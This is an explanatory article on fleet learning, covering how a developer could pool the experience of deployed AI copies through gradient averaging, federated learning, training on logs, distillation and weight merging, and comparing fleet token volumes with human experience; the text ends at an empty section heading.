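# Fleet learning: pooling the experience of deployed AI copies instead of learning individually

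## What is fleet learning, and how does it differ from the way a person learns?

In fleet learning, a developer improves one shared AI model using the experience of its many deployed copies, then releases the improved model to all of them. In individual learning, one agent improves lastingly from its own experience, which is how people learn most of what a job requires. The difference matters for forecasts of advanced AI because many researchers consider language models' inability to learn on the job a serious obstacle, and pooling experience might let a developer get around it even if individual copies still can't learn this way.

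A new accountant at a building firm might discover over six months that the firm books customers' deposits in an unusual way, that one supplier sends every invoice twice, and that the finance director ignores any report longer than a page. Nobody wrote most of this down, but she remembers each thing after seeing it a few times, sometimes only once. When she leaves, the firm loses most of what she learned. Now suppose a language model keeps the books of a thousand firms, with one copy at each. Each copy encounters a different habit of this kind, handles it well or badly, and retains nothing when the session closes. In fleet learning, the developer collects the thousand records, retrains the model on all of them, and sends the new version back to the firms. If the retraining works, every copy can then deal with all thousand habits, including the 999 it never encountered.

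### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simulated neurons with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, pointed out in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that programmers write only a short piece of code, which specifies how the weights should change. The weights themselves, of which there are trillions, come from the data. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better or earns a higher score on some task.

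A model's weights stay fixed once a developer deploys it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, and all copies of a version use the same weights.

A copy can still adapt during a session through in-context learning, which means adjusting to the material in its current input without any change to its weights. This can be quite effective. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described drafting essays with a model. The first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them, the model's later suggestions were good. That improvement was lost when the session ended. Chatbots that seem to remember their users mostly keep notes in a separate database and consult them later, which Transformer compares to a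 man with amnesia who has to check what he wrote down.

Continual learning would go further. A model would retain what it learns during use without losing earlier abilities. Keeping those earlier abilities is the difficult part, because a neural network's knowledge is spread across its weights and training on new material tends to overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The human brain divides the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

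Sample efficiency is a separate quality. It refers to how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In a comment under Patel's essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described it as how much a learner gains from each update. He wrote that the AI systems of mid-2025 were worse than people in two respects, sample efficiency and reliably judging their own work. A learner can have sample efficiency without continual learning, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. A model could update its weights after every session and still need ten thousand sessions to learn what the accountant learns from three. Fleet learning is a proposal for doing without either, at least for a while.

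### The argument

In its simplest form, the case for fleet learning has four premises and a conclusion. How far each of them holds depends on questions of fact.

1. All copies of a version share the same weights. This is true by construction, until a developer decides to train separate weights for each customer. Whether such weights, or notes and stored memory, can supply what a shared model lacks is an open question.
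2. Different copies meet different experience. What counts here is how much experience a fleet gathers compared with a human lifetime, which the statistician Jacob Steinhardt has tried to estimate, and how much each additional copy adds when thousands of others already do similar work.
3. The developer can turn that experience into training data. This depends on how the experience of many copies gets into one model, on what happened where companies have tried it, and on whether they can pool the records without exposing customers' secrets or letting in corrupted material.
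4. One update to the shared weights serves every copy. The premise is weak if the skills do not carry over to new situations or do not last, if pooled retraining misses the local knowledge that a job turns on, or if a lesson takes so long to reach every copy that it is out of date on arrival.
5. Therefore the developer pays the cost of learning once, however many copies use the result, and a slow learner can still be a cheap one. How far this makes human-like sample efficiency unnecessary is the question on which the forecasts divide.

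The conclusion rests on amortisation, which here means spreading the examples needed to learn a skill over every later use of it. Suppose a person learns to spot a certain kind of bookkeeping error from 20 examples and a model needs 2,000, a hundred times as many. A thousand copies of the model can supply those 2,000 examples if each meets two, whereas a thousand accountants, each learning alone, would need 20,000 in total. In general, a model that needs *k* times as many examples as a person uses fewer in total than *N* separate people when *N* is larger than *k*.

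This sum leaves out the computation needed for retraining and assumes that the thousand copies met the same kind of error. In the building firm example, each copy met a different habit, once, and a model that needs 2,000 examples will learn little from one. The copies' experiences therefore have to differ enough for the extra copies to add something, but overlap enough for a lesson to come up as often as a slow learner needs. Fleet learning looks most promising for things that recur across firms in varying forms, such as the ways invoices go wrong or the right moment to ask a client about a missing receipt, and least promising for things particular to one firm, such as the finance director's taste in reports.

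Training a person takes a lot of time and money, and it has to be repeated for each new person. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that in many jobs employees are not profitable for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency that the public has to subsidise. He also gave a figure of one hour of learning for every two hours of work, with a little less than half of that learning on the job. This figure is only a guess, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus made and he found reasonable. His larger point, which does not depend on it, is that few firms have invested nearly as much in an AI system as they do in an employee, and that if they did, they could copy the result.

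### Hinton's two kinds of intelligence

The first part of the argument, that copies can pool what they learn, owes most to Hinton. His paper *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) contains an early version, as a technical remark about machine vision. Networks that process different parts of an image can share knowledge by distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce the outputs of another. Hinton judged distillation less effective than sharing weights, but it works quite well and does not require the networks' inputs to have the same structure. He had based the method on how scientists in a community learn from each other.

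Hinton later widened the remark into a contrast between digital and biological intelligence, in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. He writes that digital computers use a great deal of energy and require precise manufacture, but exactly the same model can run on many of them. A brain, or an analogue computer that imitated one, saves energy by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge therefore works only on that hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A younger machine can acquire the knowledge only by mimicking the older one's outputs. This is distillation again, and Hinton calls it slow and painful. By contrast, thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes.

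The mechanism is simple enough to write down. As Hinton explained to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* excerpts, each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb the data it has seen, and then all copies adopt the average. If the shared weights are *w* and copy *i* arrives at a change Δ*ᵢ*, every one of the *N* copies ends up with

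*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

Hinton said that when copies of a model with a trillion connections share weights, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits. People have to rely on language, and he estimated that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to a Stellar Moments summary of one of his talks. At that rate, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of nonstop talking at one sentence every five seconds. In another talk summarised by Stellar Moments, he asked his audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course, share weights as they go, and after a few years all know the content of a thousand courses.

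The abstract of Hinton's 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", and elsewhere the factor is billions. The factor varies because it measures the capacity of the channel, which grows with the number of weights. It does not measure how much faster a fleet learns, because an average transmits every weight, including those that hold nothing new. Averaging also divides by *N*, so a lesson that only one copy in a thousand encountered enters the average at a thousandth of its original strength. A single round of averaging therefore does not achieve what Hinton describes when he compares the copies to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár has also objected to Hinton's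 argument, over what further copies contribute.

The Korean OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects to Hinton's repeated statement that the copies do "exactly" the same thing, because it leads the public to imagine copies that learn on the spot and share the result at once. According to the article, deployed language models do not learn in real time. They learn almost entirely while the developer prepares a new version, and what users take for learning is stored conversation. The article adds that data on one server might push a weight up while data on another pushes it down. The article is correct about timing, and Hinton's presentation has a gap here. Developers do split training data among many copies of a model and combine the resulting changes, but they do so in the data centre before release, and we can infer little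 from it about copies at work in a thousand firms. Conflicting signals are a smaller concern, since ordinary training has to reconcile conflicting examples all the time. Fleet learning also does not require instant sharing. If the developer trained a new version on what the previous version's copies met, that would satisfy every premise of the argument, with a delay.

### Patel's intelligence explosion

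Patel's essay, published on 2 June 2025, the day of Hinton's lecture in Bristol, extends the idea from the data centre to the workplace. Most of it is pessimistic. Patel argued that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that models could do nothing comparable. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play from written notes on what went wrong.

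Patel said that if somebody solved the problem, AI systems would spread through the economy and learn their jobs as people do, but they could also "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so that in effect one AI would be learning every job in the world. An intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems. Patel suggested that a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" could come from merged work experience alone, with no further progress in algorithms. Greenblatt replied that it might be slower if sample-efficient learning needed a lot of computing power.

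Patel's explosion assumes that copies already learn well individually before their learning is merged. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would, and he gave even odds of that by 2032. The fleet-learning argument does not require this step, since the copies may retain nothing and all lasting learning takes place in the shared model. Patel did not think this would be enough. He wrote that more data without progress in continual learning would leave white-collar work in a substantially similar position. His essay is therefore a source for the idea of merging what copies learn, but not for the idea that copies can do without individual learning, and anyone who cites the explosion in support of plain pooled retraining leaves out an assumption it depends on.

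Others were more willing to skip the first step. In his comment at the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt expected AI systems to make up for poor sample efficiency with various tricks, including "learn once deploy many" strategies that use far more data than any person sees. He thought AI would probably automate AI research fully before it matched the best human sample efficiency on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described an intermediate stage in which the developer adds a round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's forecast. These are forecasts by informed people, but none included a measurement of how much a model gains from its copies' work experience.

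Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score), has taken the opposite approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed present a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it need constant updating, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, pooling becomes an addition to individual learning, much as Patel imagined. If the cure is slow to arrive, developers will have to find out how much pooling alone can achieve.

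## How does the experience of many copies get into one model?

Copies can send the developer's central model proposed changes to its weights, records of what happened in their sessions, or their own weights after they have learned their jobs. The choice affects how much data they send and which lessons reach the central model.

### Averaging the copies' updates

The weight changes that Hinton's copies average come from an error, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall from the right answers. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the error rises when that weight increases. Moving every weight a small step against its entry therefore lowers the error. If the copies hold equal amounts of data and copy *i* computes the gradient *gᵢ* on its own share, the rule is

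new weights = old weights − *η* × mean of (*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, …)

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each copy sends its gradient to the centre, the centre averages the gradients and takes the step, and every copy receives the new weights.

Suppose the model has a single weight, now at 1, and three copies work at three firms. The weight that best fits each firm's records is 2 at the first, 3 at the second and 7 at the third. At the first two firms, the gradient is the current weight minus the best one. At the third, it is four times that difference, because the error grows faster as the weight moves away from its best value. The three gradients are −1, −2 and −24, and their mean is −9. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight rises by 2.25, to 3.25. In the next round the gradients are 1.25, 0.25 and −15, their mean is −4.5, and the weight rises to 4.375. Each round halves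 the remaining distance to 5.5, where the three gradients add up to zero.

The value 5.5 gives the lowest total error, though it isn't exactly right for any of the firms. A real network is more flexible because its billions of weights let it handle each firm's invoices differently, as long as something in the input identifies the firm.

Data centre links are fast enough to send one number per weight after every step, but phone connections are too slow. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current weights. Each phone trains on its own data for several steps and sends back its updated weights. The server averages them, counting phones with more data more heavily, and starts the next round. The data stays on the phone,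 although that alone does not guarantee privacy.

Federated averaging can take far fewer rounds than averaging after every step. McMahan and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 simulated phones. Averaging after every step took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while federated averaging took 20 when each phone made five passes over its own images per round. When they sorted the images so that most phones held only two of the ten digits, the same settings took 229 rounds, and some other settings took more rounds than averaging after every step.

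In the toy case, if each of the three copies trains until it has nothing left to gain before reporting back, they arrive at 2, 3 and 7, and the average is 4 instead of 5.5. That average reflects where each copy ended up but no longer how much each firm's errors mattered. Even two local steps per round shift the resting point from 5.5 to 4.9. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD* and prove that it slows federated averaging even when every copy takes part and uses all its data. Shorter steps limit the drift, but training then needs more rounds, which the method was meant to reduce.

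In Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, each copy estimates the direction in which its own data usually pulls the model, and keeps a second estimate for the whole fleet. It then corrects every local step by the difference. They proved that training with this correction converges however much the data differ. Each copy must keep its own estimate from one round to the next, which is possible for a copy permanently assigned to one firm but not for a chat session that closes after ten minutes.

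Differing data doesn't always do harm. McMahan and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare's plays, with one simulated phone for each of 1,146 speaking roles, and reached their target in 41 rounds. When they shuffled the lines evenly among the phones, training took 192 rounds. They suspected that a few roles with many lines made training on the phones especially productive. A fleet of bookkeeping copies probably resembles the Shakespeare experiment more than the digit experiment, since firms differ in their habits but share a language and most accounting rules. But none of the models in these experiments had more than five million weights.

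Averaging also doesn't supply the right answer that each copy needs to measure its error and compute a gradient. McMahan and colleagues chose tasks in which ordinary use provides one. For example, a phone keyboard's prediction of the next word can be checked against what the user types a moment later. Google has since trained its keyboard this way. The copy at the building firm gets no such answer when it books a deposit wrongly. Large language models also mostly run on servers, where the session record is already stored, so a developer with permission to use the record has little reason to send gradients instead.

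### Training on pooled logs

In the second route, the developer collects a log of each session from the copy, containing the request, the model's steps, the output of any tools and the user's replies. The developer discards broken or duplicate sessions and those it is not permitted to use, scores the rest, trains the shared weights on them, tests the result and releases it as a new checkpoint. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a loop in commercial use at the code-editor company Cursor. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from Applied Compute said that the company updates its clients' agents from production logs, either in a single batch or continuously while the model is serving. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it concerns logs from one client at a time, a narrower pool than the thousand firms in the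 bookkeeping example.

Once the sessions have scores, the developer can train on them in two ways. Imitation keeps only the good sessions and makes the model more likely to produce what the copies did in them. RL also uses the bad ones. In its simplest form, each session changes the weights in proportion to

(score − average score) × gradient of the log-probability of the session.

If four sessions score 1, 1, 0 and 0, imitation trains the model to copy the first two and ignores the rest. RL makes the behavior in the first two more likely and the behavior in the last two less likely, so the model also learns from failure. Both methods need the copies to have done something worth reinforcing. If no copy ever noticed that the supplier sends each invoice twice, no session shows the model how to handle it. User corrections can provide the missing example. When a bookkeeper rewrites an entry,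 the model can train on the rewritten version.

Everything depends on the score, and the available signals each miss something:

- **Edits kept.** The software checks whether the user left the model's change in place. This costs nothing and covers almost every session, but people keep bad changes that they never looked at and delete good ones when plans change. The signal also carries no information about changes that the copy ought to have made and didn't.
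- **Tests passed.** A test gives the same verdict every time, though only on what its author thought to check. A ledger can balance perfectly with the deposits in the wrong account.
- **Complaints.** A complaint is fairly good evidence that something went wrong, but it often leaves out what the right answer would have been. Many dissatisfied users simply stop using the product, and their sessions look the same as those of satisfied ones.
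- **Explicit ratings.** Here the developer asks the question directly. Few people answer, those who do may not be typical, and they can only judge what they can see. A confident wrong answer may well get a better rating than a correct one full of caveats.

These signals all miss a mistake found in the year-end audit unless someone traces it back to the session that caused it. A single score for a fifty-step session also doesn't show which step went wrong.

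One way to rely less on such scores is to test whether a batch of data improves the model before adding it to the pool. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRSI*, did this with robots. An AI agent collected demonstrations of movements that a robot kept getting wrong, and briefly trained a temporary copy of the robot's model on each set. It accepted a set only if the temporary copy succeeded more often, pooled the accepted sets from all tasks, and trained one specialist model on them. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks that the robot's model had not trained on, success rose from 4.6% to 9.9% with better tools and procedures alone, and to 13.3% with the specialist as well. Collecting demonstrations for every movement, including those that already worked, required almost three times as many and raised success to only 11.1%. The gains were uneven, and adding the specialist lowered success at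 washing fruit in a colander from 48% to 32%. The result supports testing data before pooling it, but all the experience came from a development process in simulation, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on the logs of a commercial fleet.

### Distilling specialists into one model

The copies can also learn individually first and pool what they learned later. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reported a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that agents could learn on the job, each starting with a common core of reasoning ability and the knowledge its job requires. A central model would then absorb what many agents had learned at once, by distillation. Like Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion, the proposal assumes that individual agents can learn. In earlier, similar work, Fostiropoulos, Zhu and Itti (2023), in *Batch Model Consolidation*,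 trained several expert models in parallel on separate tasks and consolidated them in batches.

Laboratories already do the second half of this. They train specialists in mathematics, coding, search and so on, and then distil all of them into the model they release. In the usual method, the student model writes its own answer to a prompt. At each token, a specialist acting as teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token, and training reduces the divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

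*D* = sum over tokens *x* of *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

where *p* stands for the student's probabilities and *q* for the teacher's. Suppose the student, asked how to book a customer's deposit, gives "liability" a probability of 0.9 and "revenue" 0.1, while a specialist trained at the building firm gives 0.1 and 0.9. Then *D* is about 1.76, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree. The student gets a correction at every token, where a pooled log may offer one score for a whole session.

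*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this method as an alternative to merging parameters or training on fixed sets of experts' answers. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve teachers, whose developers sent each prompt to exactly one of them. The teachers had 250 billion weights each and would not all fit on the processors at once, so the developers kept them in ordinary memory and swapped in the one assigned to each prompt.

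Choosing prompts for a thousand teachers from a thousand firms would be a harder problem than storage. A teacher passes on only what the prompts bring out. A laboratory knows what its mathematics specialist is for and has plenty of mathematics problems to give it, but the centre doesn't know what the copy at the building firm learned in six months. It would need a prompt about deposits at that firm, and would probably need the logs to write one. It would also have to keep the main model from applying the lesson elsewhere, because booking deposits as revenue would be wrong at almost every other firm. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel allowed that bringing many separately updated sets of weights back into the main model might be harder than updating one user's weights, though he expected somebody to solve the problem eventually.

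### Merging weights and adapters

In merging, the centre combines the weights of several specialists by arithmetic, without a teaching step. Often each specialist is only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model. The common type, LoRA, represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million, so the adapter takes less computing to train and less bandwidth to send.

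Merging works only if the specialists started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, and the result was far worse than either. When the two had a common start, the average was better than both. Copies of one version satisfy this condition automatically. If *τ* is the difference between a specialist's weights and those of the shared model, the simplest merge of *K* specialists is

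merged weights = shared weights + *c* × (*τ*₁ + … + *τ_K*) / *K*

with *c* setting how strongly the change applies. Interference arises where the specialists disagree. If one raised a weight by 2 and the other lowered it by 2, the average is zero and both lessons vanish. If one raised it by 2 and the other left it alone, the lesson survives at half strength. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure interference as the variance of the specialists' changes, which comes to 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

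Merging can fail even with only two specialists. Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a coding model that scored 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The merged model scored 22.0%. Of the 22 merges they examined, seven scored well below the shared model the specialists had come from, and the other 15 were harmless. Their repair averages the specialists' changes to the shared model, then removes those that are small compared with the disagreement between the specialists. It raised the merged model's score to 81.4%. On a harder set of maths problems, however, the repaired model scored 30.2% and the mathematics specialist 53.6%, which means the repaired model still lacked much of the specialist's advantage.

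Small adapters do less damage, but the damage accumulates as more are added. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters to one model, and its score fell by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on a set of programming problems. Halving the size of every adapter's change restored the GSM8K score almost completely and the programming score partly. None of the four adapters had improved GSM8K by itself, so this test could show only that the model kept its old abilities. Halving a change also weakens whatever it taught. They also found that an adapter made for a slightly different version of the base model roughly doubled the damage on GSM8K. A fleet would have this problem whenever the developer released a new version while adapters trained on the old one were still in use.

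Published results disagree about what happens as the number grows:

- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, merged between two and ten adapters. With one method, accuracy on common-sense questions was 64.5% with two, 71.1% with six and 69.9% with ten.
- *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports prediction error that keeps falling, roughly in line with 1/(*k* + *b*) for *k* specialists and a constant *b*. Most of the gain has arrived by the fifth or sixth.
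- *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) reports that accuracy at choosing a suitable model for a task declined as more adapters, each trained on separate experience, went into the merge. This happened with all three merging methods.
- Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, stored the contents of one research paper in each adapter and merged between one and five. Answers were best with one adapter and got worse with each addition, even though they merged only the adapters that the question called for.

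Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the variance of the merged weights. If the specialists' changes have variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, an equal-weight merge of *n* specialists has variance *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). Merging five specialists achieves 80% of the possible reduction in variance and merging ten achieves 90%, so later ones add little. The formula describes only the weights, and its link to performance is an assumption.

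Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of knowledge being merged. Specialist models with broad skills overlap, and averaging them can strengthen what they have in common. But a fact from one paper is stored in only one adapter, and each additional adapter dilutes it. Most of what the accountant learned at the building firm was like that fact, so merging is poorly suited to the lessons that copies would be most likely to learn individually.

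Merging works less well when the copies have trained for longer. In the image experiments of *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), specialist models trained for 2,048 steps were 1.6 points more accurate than those trained for 256, but with the common merging methods they produced merged models that were about 3% less accurate. Lee and colleagues found that their measure of expected damage grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Agents that work for six months before pooling, as Millidge's would, could therefore be harder to merge than agents that pool every week. Training adapters with merging in mind helps. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how far an adapter may alter the most sensitive directions in the weights, which cut the average loss from merging from 13.8 points to 4.7.

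Developers can also combine the routes. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes merging five specialists into a good starting point for the student, then using the same five as its teachers. An earlier comparison, *Distributed Continual Learning* (2024), found that as tasks grew complex, agents gained more from sharing parameters than from sharing data. Sharing separate modules worked best, and the gains from different kinds of sharing could add up.

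The table lists the commercial status of each route. Laboratories distil specialist models they trained themselves, and Lee and colleagues cite Cohere as a company that uses merging in its production models. Distilling or merging agents that learned at customers' workplaces is still a research proposal.

| Route | What leaves the copy | What the shared model can learn | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
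| Averaged gradients | One number per weight, after every step | Anything with a measurable error | Heavy traffic, and each copy needs a right answer to learn from | Standard inside data centres |
| Federated averaging | Updated weights, after several local steps | The same, with fewer exchanges | Copies drift apart when their data differ | Commercial in phone keyboards |
| Pooled logs | Session records and users' reactions | Behaviour that some copy showed or some user corrected | The score may not match real success | Commercial |
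| Distilled specialists | A specialist's weights, for use as a teacher | Skills that the centre has prompts to bring out | The centre must know what to ask which teacher | Commercial for laboratory-trained specialists, research for agents that learned on the job |
| Merged weights or adapters | A specialist's weights or adapter, sent once | A handful of compatible skills | Interference, which hits isolated facts hardest | Commercial for laboratory-trained specialists, research for agents that learned on the job |

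## How much experience does a fleet gather compared with a human lifetime?

When a developer trains on pooled session logs, the fleet's experience is the text in those logs, which can be measured in tokens. Human experience can be measured on the same scale by counting the words a person hears and reads. This measure is crude, since a thousand tokens of small talk count as much as a thousand tokens of expert correction, but it is good enough to tell whether a fleet gathers ten times as much experience as a person or ten million times as much.

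### A childhood in tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. He doesn't spell out the steps, but 200 million tokens are about 150 million words, which would take 75,000 hours, or between 11 and 12 hours a day for 18 years. At 16 hours a day, the total would be 280 million tokens, a difference too small to matter next to the other uncertainties.

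Counting sight, sound and the other senses as well as language, Patel estimates that a child probably takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Ten billion would be 50 times the 200 million tokens for language alone, and 200 billion would be 1,000 times. He discounts this larger total because blind or deaf people may lack skill with the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, which is evidently enough.

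This is good evidence that people can do without any one sense, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole contributes little. A blind child still hears and touches things, and sign language is language too. The language figure is still the fairer comparison for copies that keep books or write code, since they work almost entirely in text, though the sensory figure would be fairer for a fleet of cars or robots.

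Some people object that any lifetime count is too low, because evolution had already trained the brain before birth. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes. In his view, evolution probably found good rules for learning, and the learning still happens within a lifetime. The dispute matters less for fleets than for training from scratch, because a deployed model has also been trained before it starts work. We want to compare how much a person and a fleet each learn after that point.

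The accountant at the building firm spends about 1,000 hours at work in her first six months. At Patel's rate, she hears and reads two million words in that time, or about 2.7 million tokens, which is just over 1% of a childhood. That is enough for her to learn the firm's habits, so her half-year is a useful second unit of experience.

### Steinhardt's million copies

In 2023, Steinhardt forecast what a large language model would be like in 2030. He credited Hinton with the argument that copies could pool what they learn. He used two separate calculations to estimate how fast a fleet would learn this way, and arrived at about a million copies, each learning at human speed.

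One calculation starts from computing power. A developer trains a model by running many copies of it side by side, and still has the computers when training ends. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took as much computation as running it on 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which makes 900 billion tokens roughly 3,400 years of thinking. Because training runs were growing quickly, he projected that by 2030 the same sum would give 1.8 million years, with a middle range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasts at most 1.2 years, the computers that carried it out can run at least

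1.8 million years of work ÷ 1.2 years = 1.5 million copies at human speed.

The other calculation starts from ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 13 million a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each typically asked for a few minutes' worth of text, which adds up to about 50,000 person-days of text every day. He thought it fairly plausible that a later chatbot would get 20 times as much use, with 250 million users a day, which would bring the total to a million person-days. That is about 2,740 years, which he rounded to 2,500 years of human learning per day.

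The agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than it looks. Computing power limits how many copies a developer could run, but the number it does run depends on users, and the factor of 20 was a judgement about what seemed plausible. Still, the estimate is less extreme than it sounds, because Steinhardt assumes a high rate of human thought. He counts the words that run through a person's head, and 500 tokens a minute around the clock comes to 720,000 a day. Patel counts only the words a growing child takes in from outside, about 30,000 tokens a day. By Patel's measure, a million copies running at Steinhardt's rate would process the equivalent of 3,600 childhoods, or about 65,000 years, every day.

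### How many people use the fleets

Companies mostly publish weekly or monthly user counts, so checking Steinhardt's 250 million a day takes some inference. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in the first months of 2026, according to Il Fogliettone's *Un miliardo di utenti per OpenAI* (2026) (roughly, "A billion users for OpenAI"). That implies a daily count somewhere between about 130 million, if each person came on only one day a week, and 900 million, if everyone came every day. An average of two days a week would put it above 250 million, so ChatGPT alone has probably reached Steinhardt's figure, years ahead of 2030. OpenAI later announced more than a billion active users, but according to Il Fogliettone that number covers all its products, so it doesn't update the weekly count for ChatGPT.

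Google's figures are less precise. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, which could mean anything from 33 million to a billion people a day. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that daily users had tripled in a year, but did not give the number.

Steinhardt's other assumption, a few minutes of text per user, fits chatbots better than agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had more than five million weekly users in June 2026 (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). That is far fewer than ChatGPT had, but one Codex user can start hours of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or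 more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since January. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November. OpenAI's researchers are not typical users, but with growth like this, counting users misses most of the change.

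### How many tokens the fleets process

Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* in May that Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month across its products, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's API, which customers' software uses to call the models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up from the 7 billion a minute that Google (2025) had reported a year before. In an interview that Kantrowitz published as *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai also gave a count for a single model, Gemini 4 Argon, which used almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours.

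A trillion tokens equals the language exposure of about 5,000 childhoods, so these counts convert as follows:

| What Google counted | Published figure | Tokens a day | Childhoods a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products, May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 trillion | 530,000 |
| API traffic, October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion | 230,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, first 72 hours | Almost 25 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 42,000 |
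| Internal developer tools, May 2026 | More than 3 trillion a day | 3 trillion | 15,000 |

The rows probably overlap, so adding them would count some traffic twice. The total in the first row is about 150 times what Steinhardt's million copies would produce in a day. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Google's products process that much in a day, or at most in a week or so.

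The smallest row may be the most relevant to fleet learning. Google's own staff generated that traffic while building software, so the company can presumably use it more freely than customers' records. Pichai said the traffic had created a "powerful feedback loop" that helped improve Gemini 3.5. He didn't say whether Google trained on the sessions or its engineers simply found and reported faults faster.

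Estimates for the whole world are much less reliable. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) reports SanDisk's estimate of 150 quadrillion tokens in 2026, or about 410 trillion a day. SanDisk sells storage for AI data centres, hasn't published its inputs and calls the figures illustrative. TechRadar also cites a tally of about 370 trillion a day, but its compiler didn't explain the method either. TechRadar notes that Google counts tokens processed while SanDisk counts tokens generated, and that neither says exactly what its count includes.

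### How much of this could teach a model anything?

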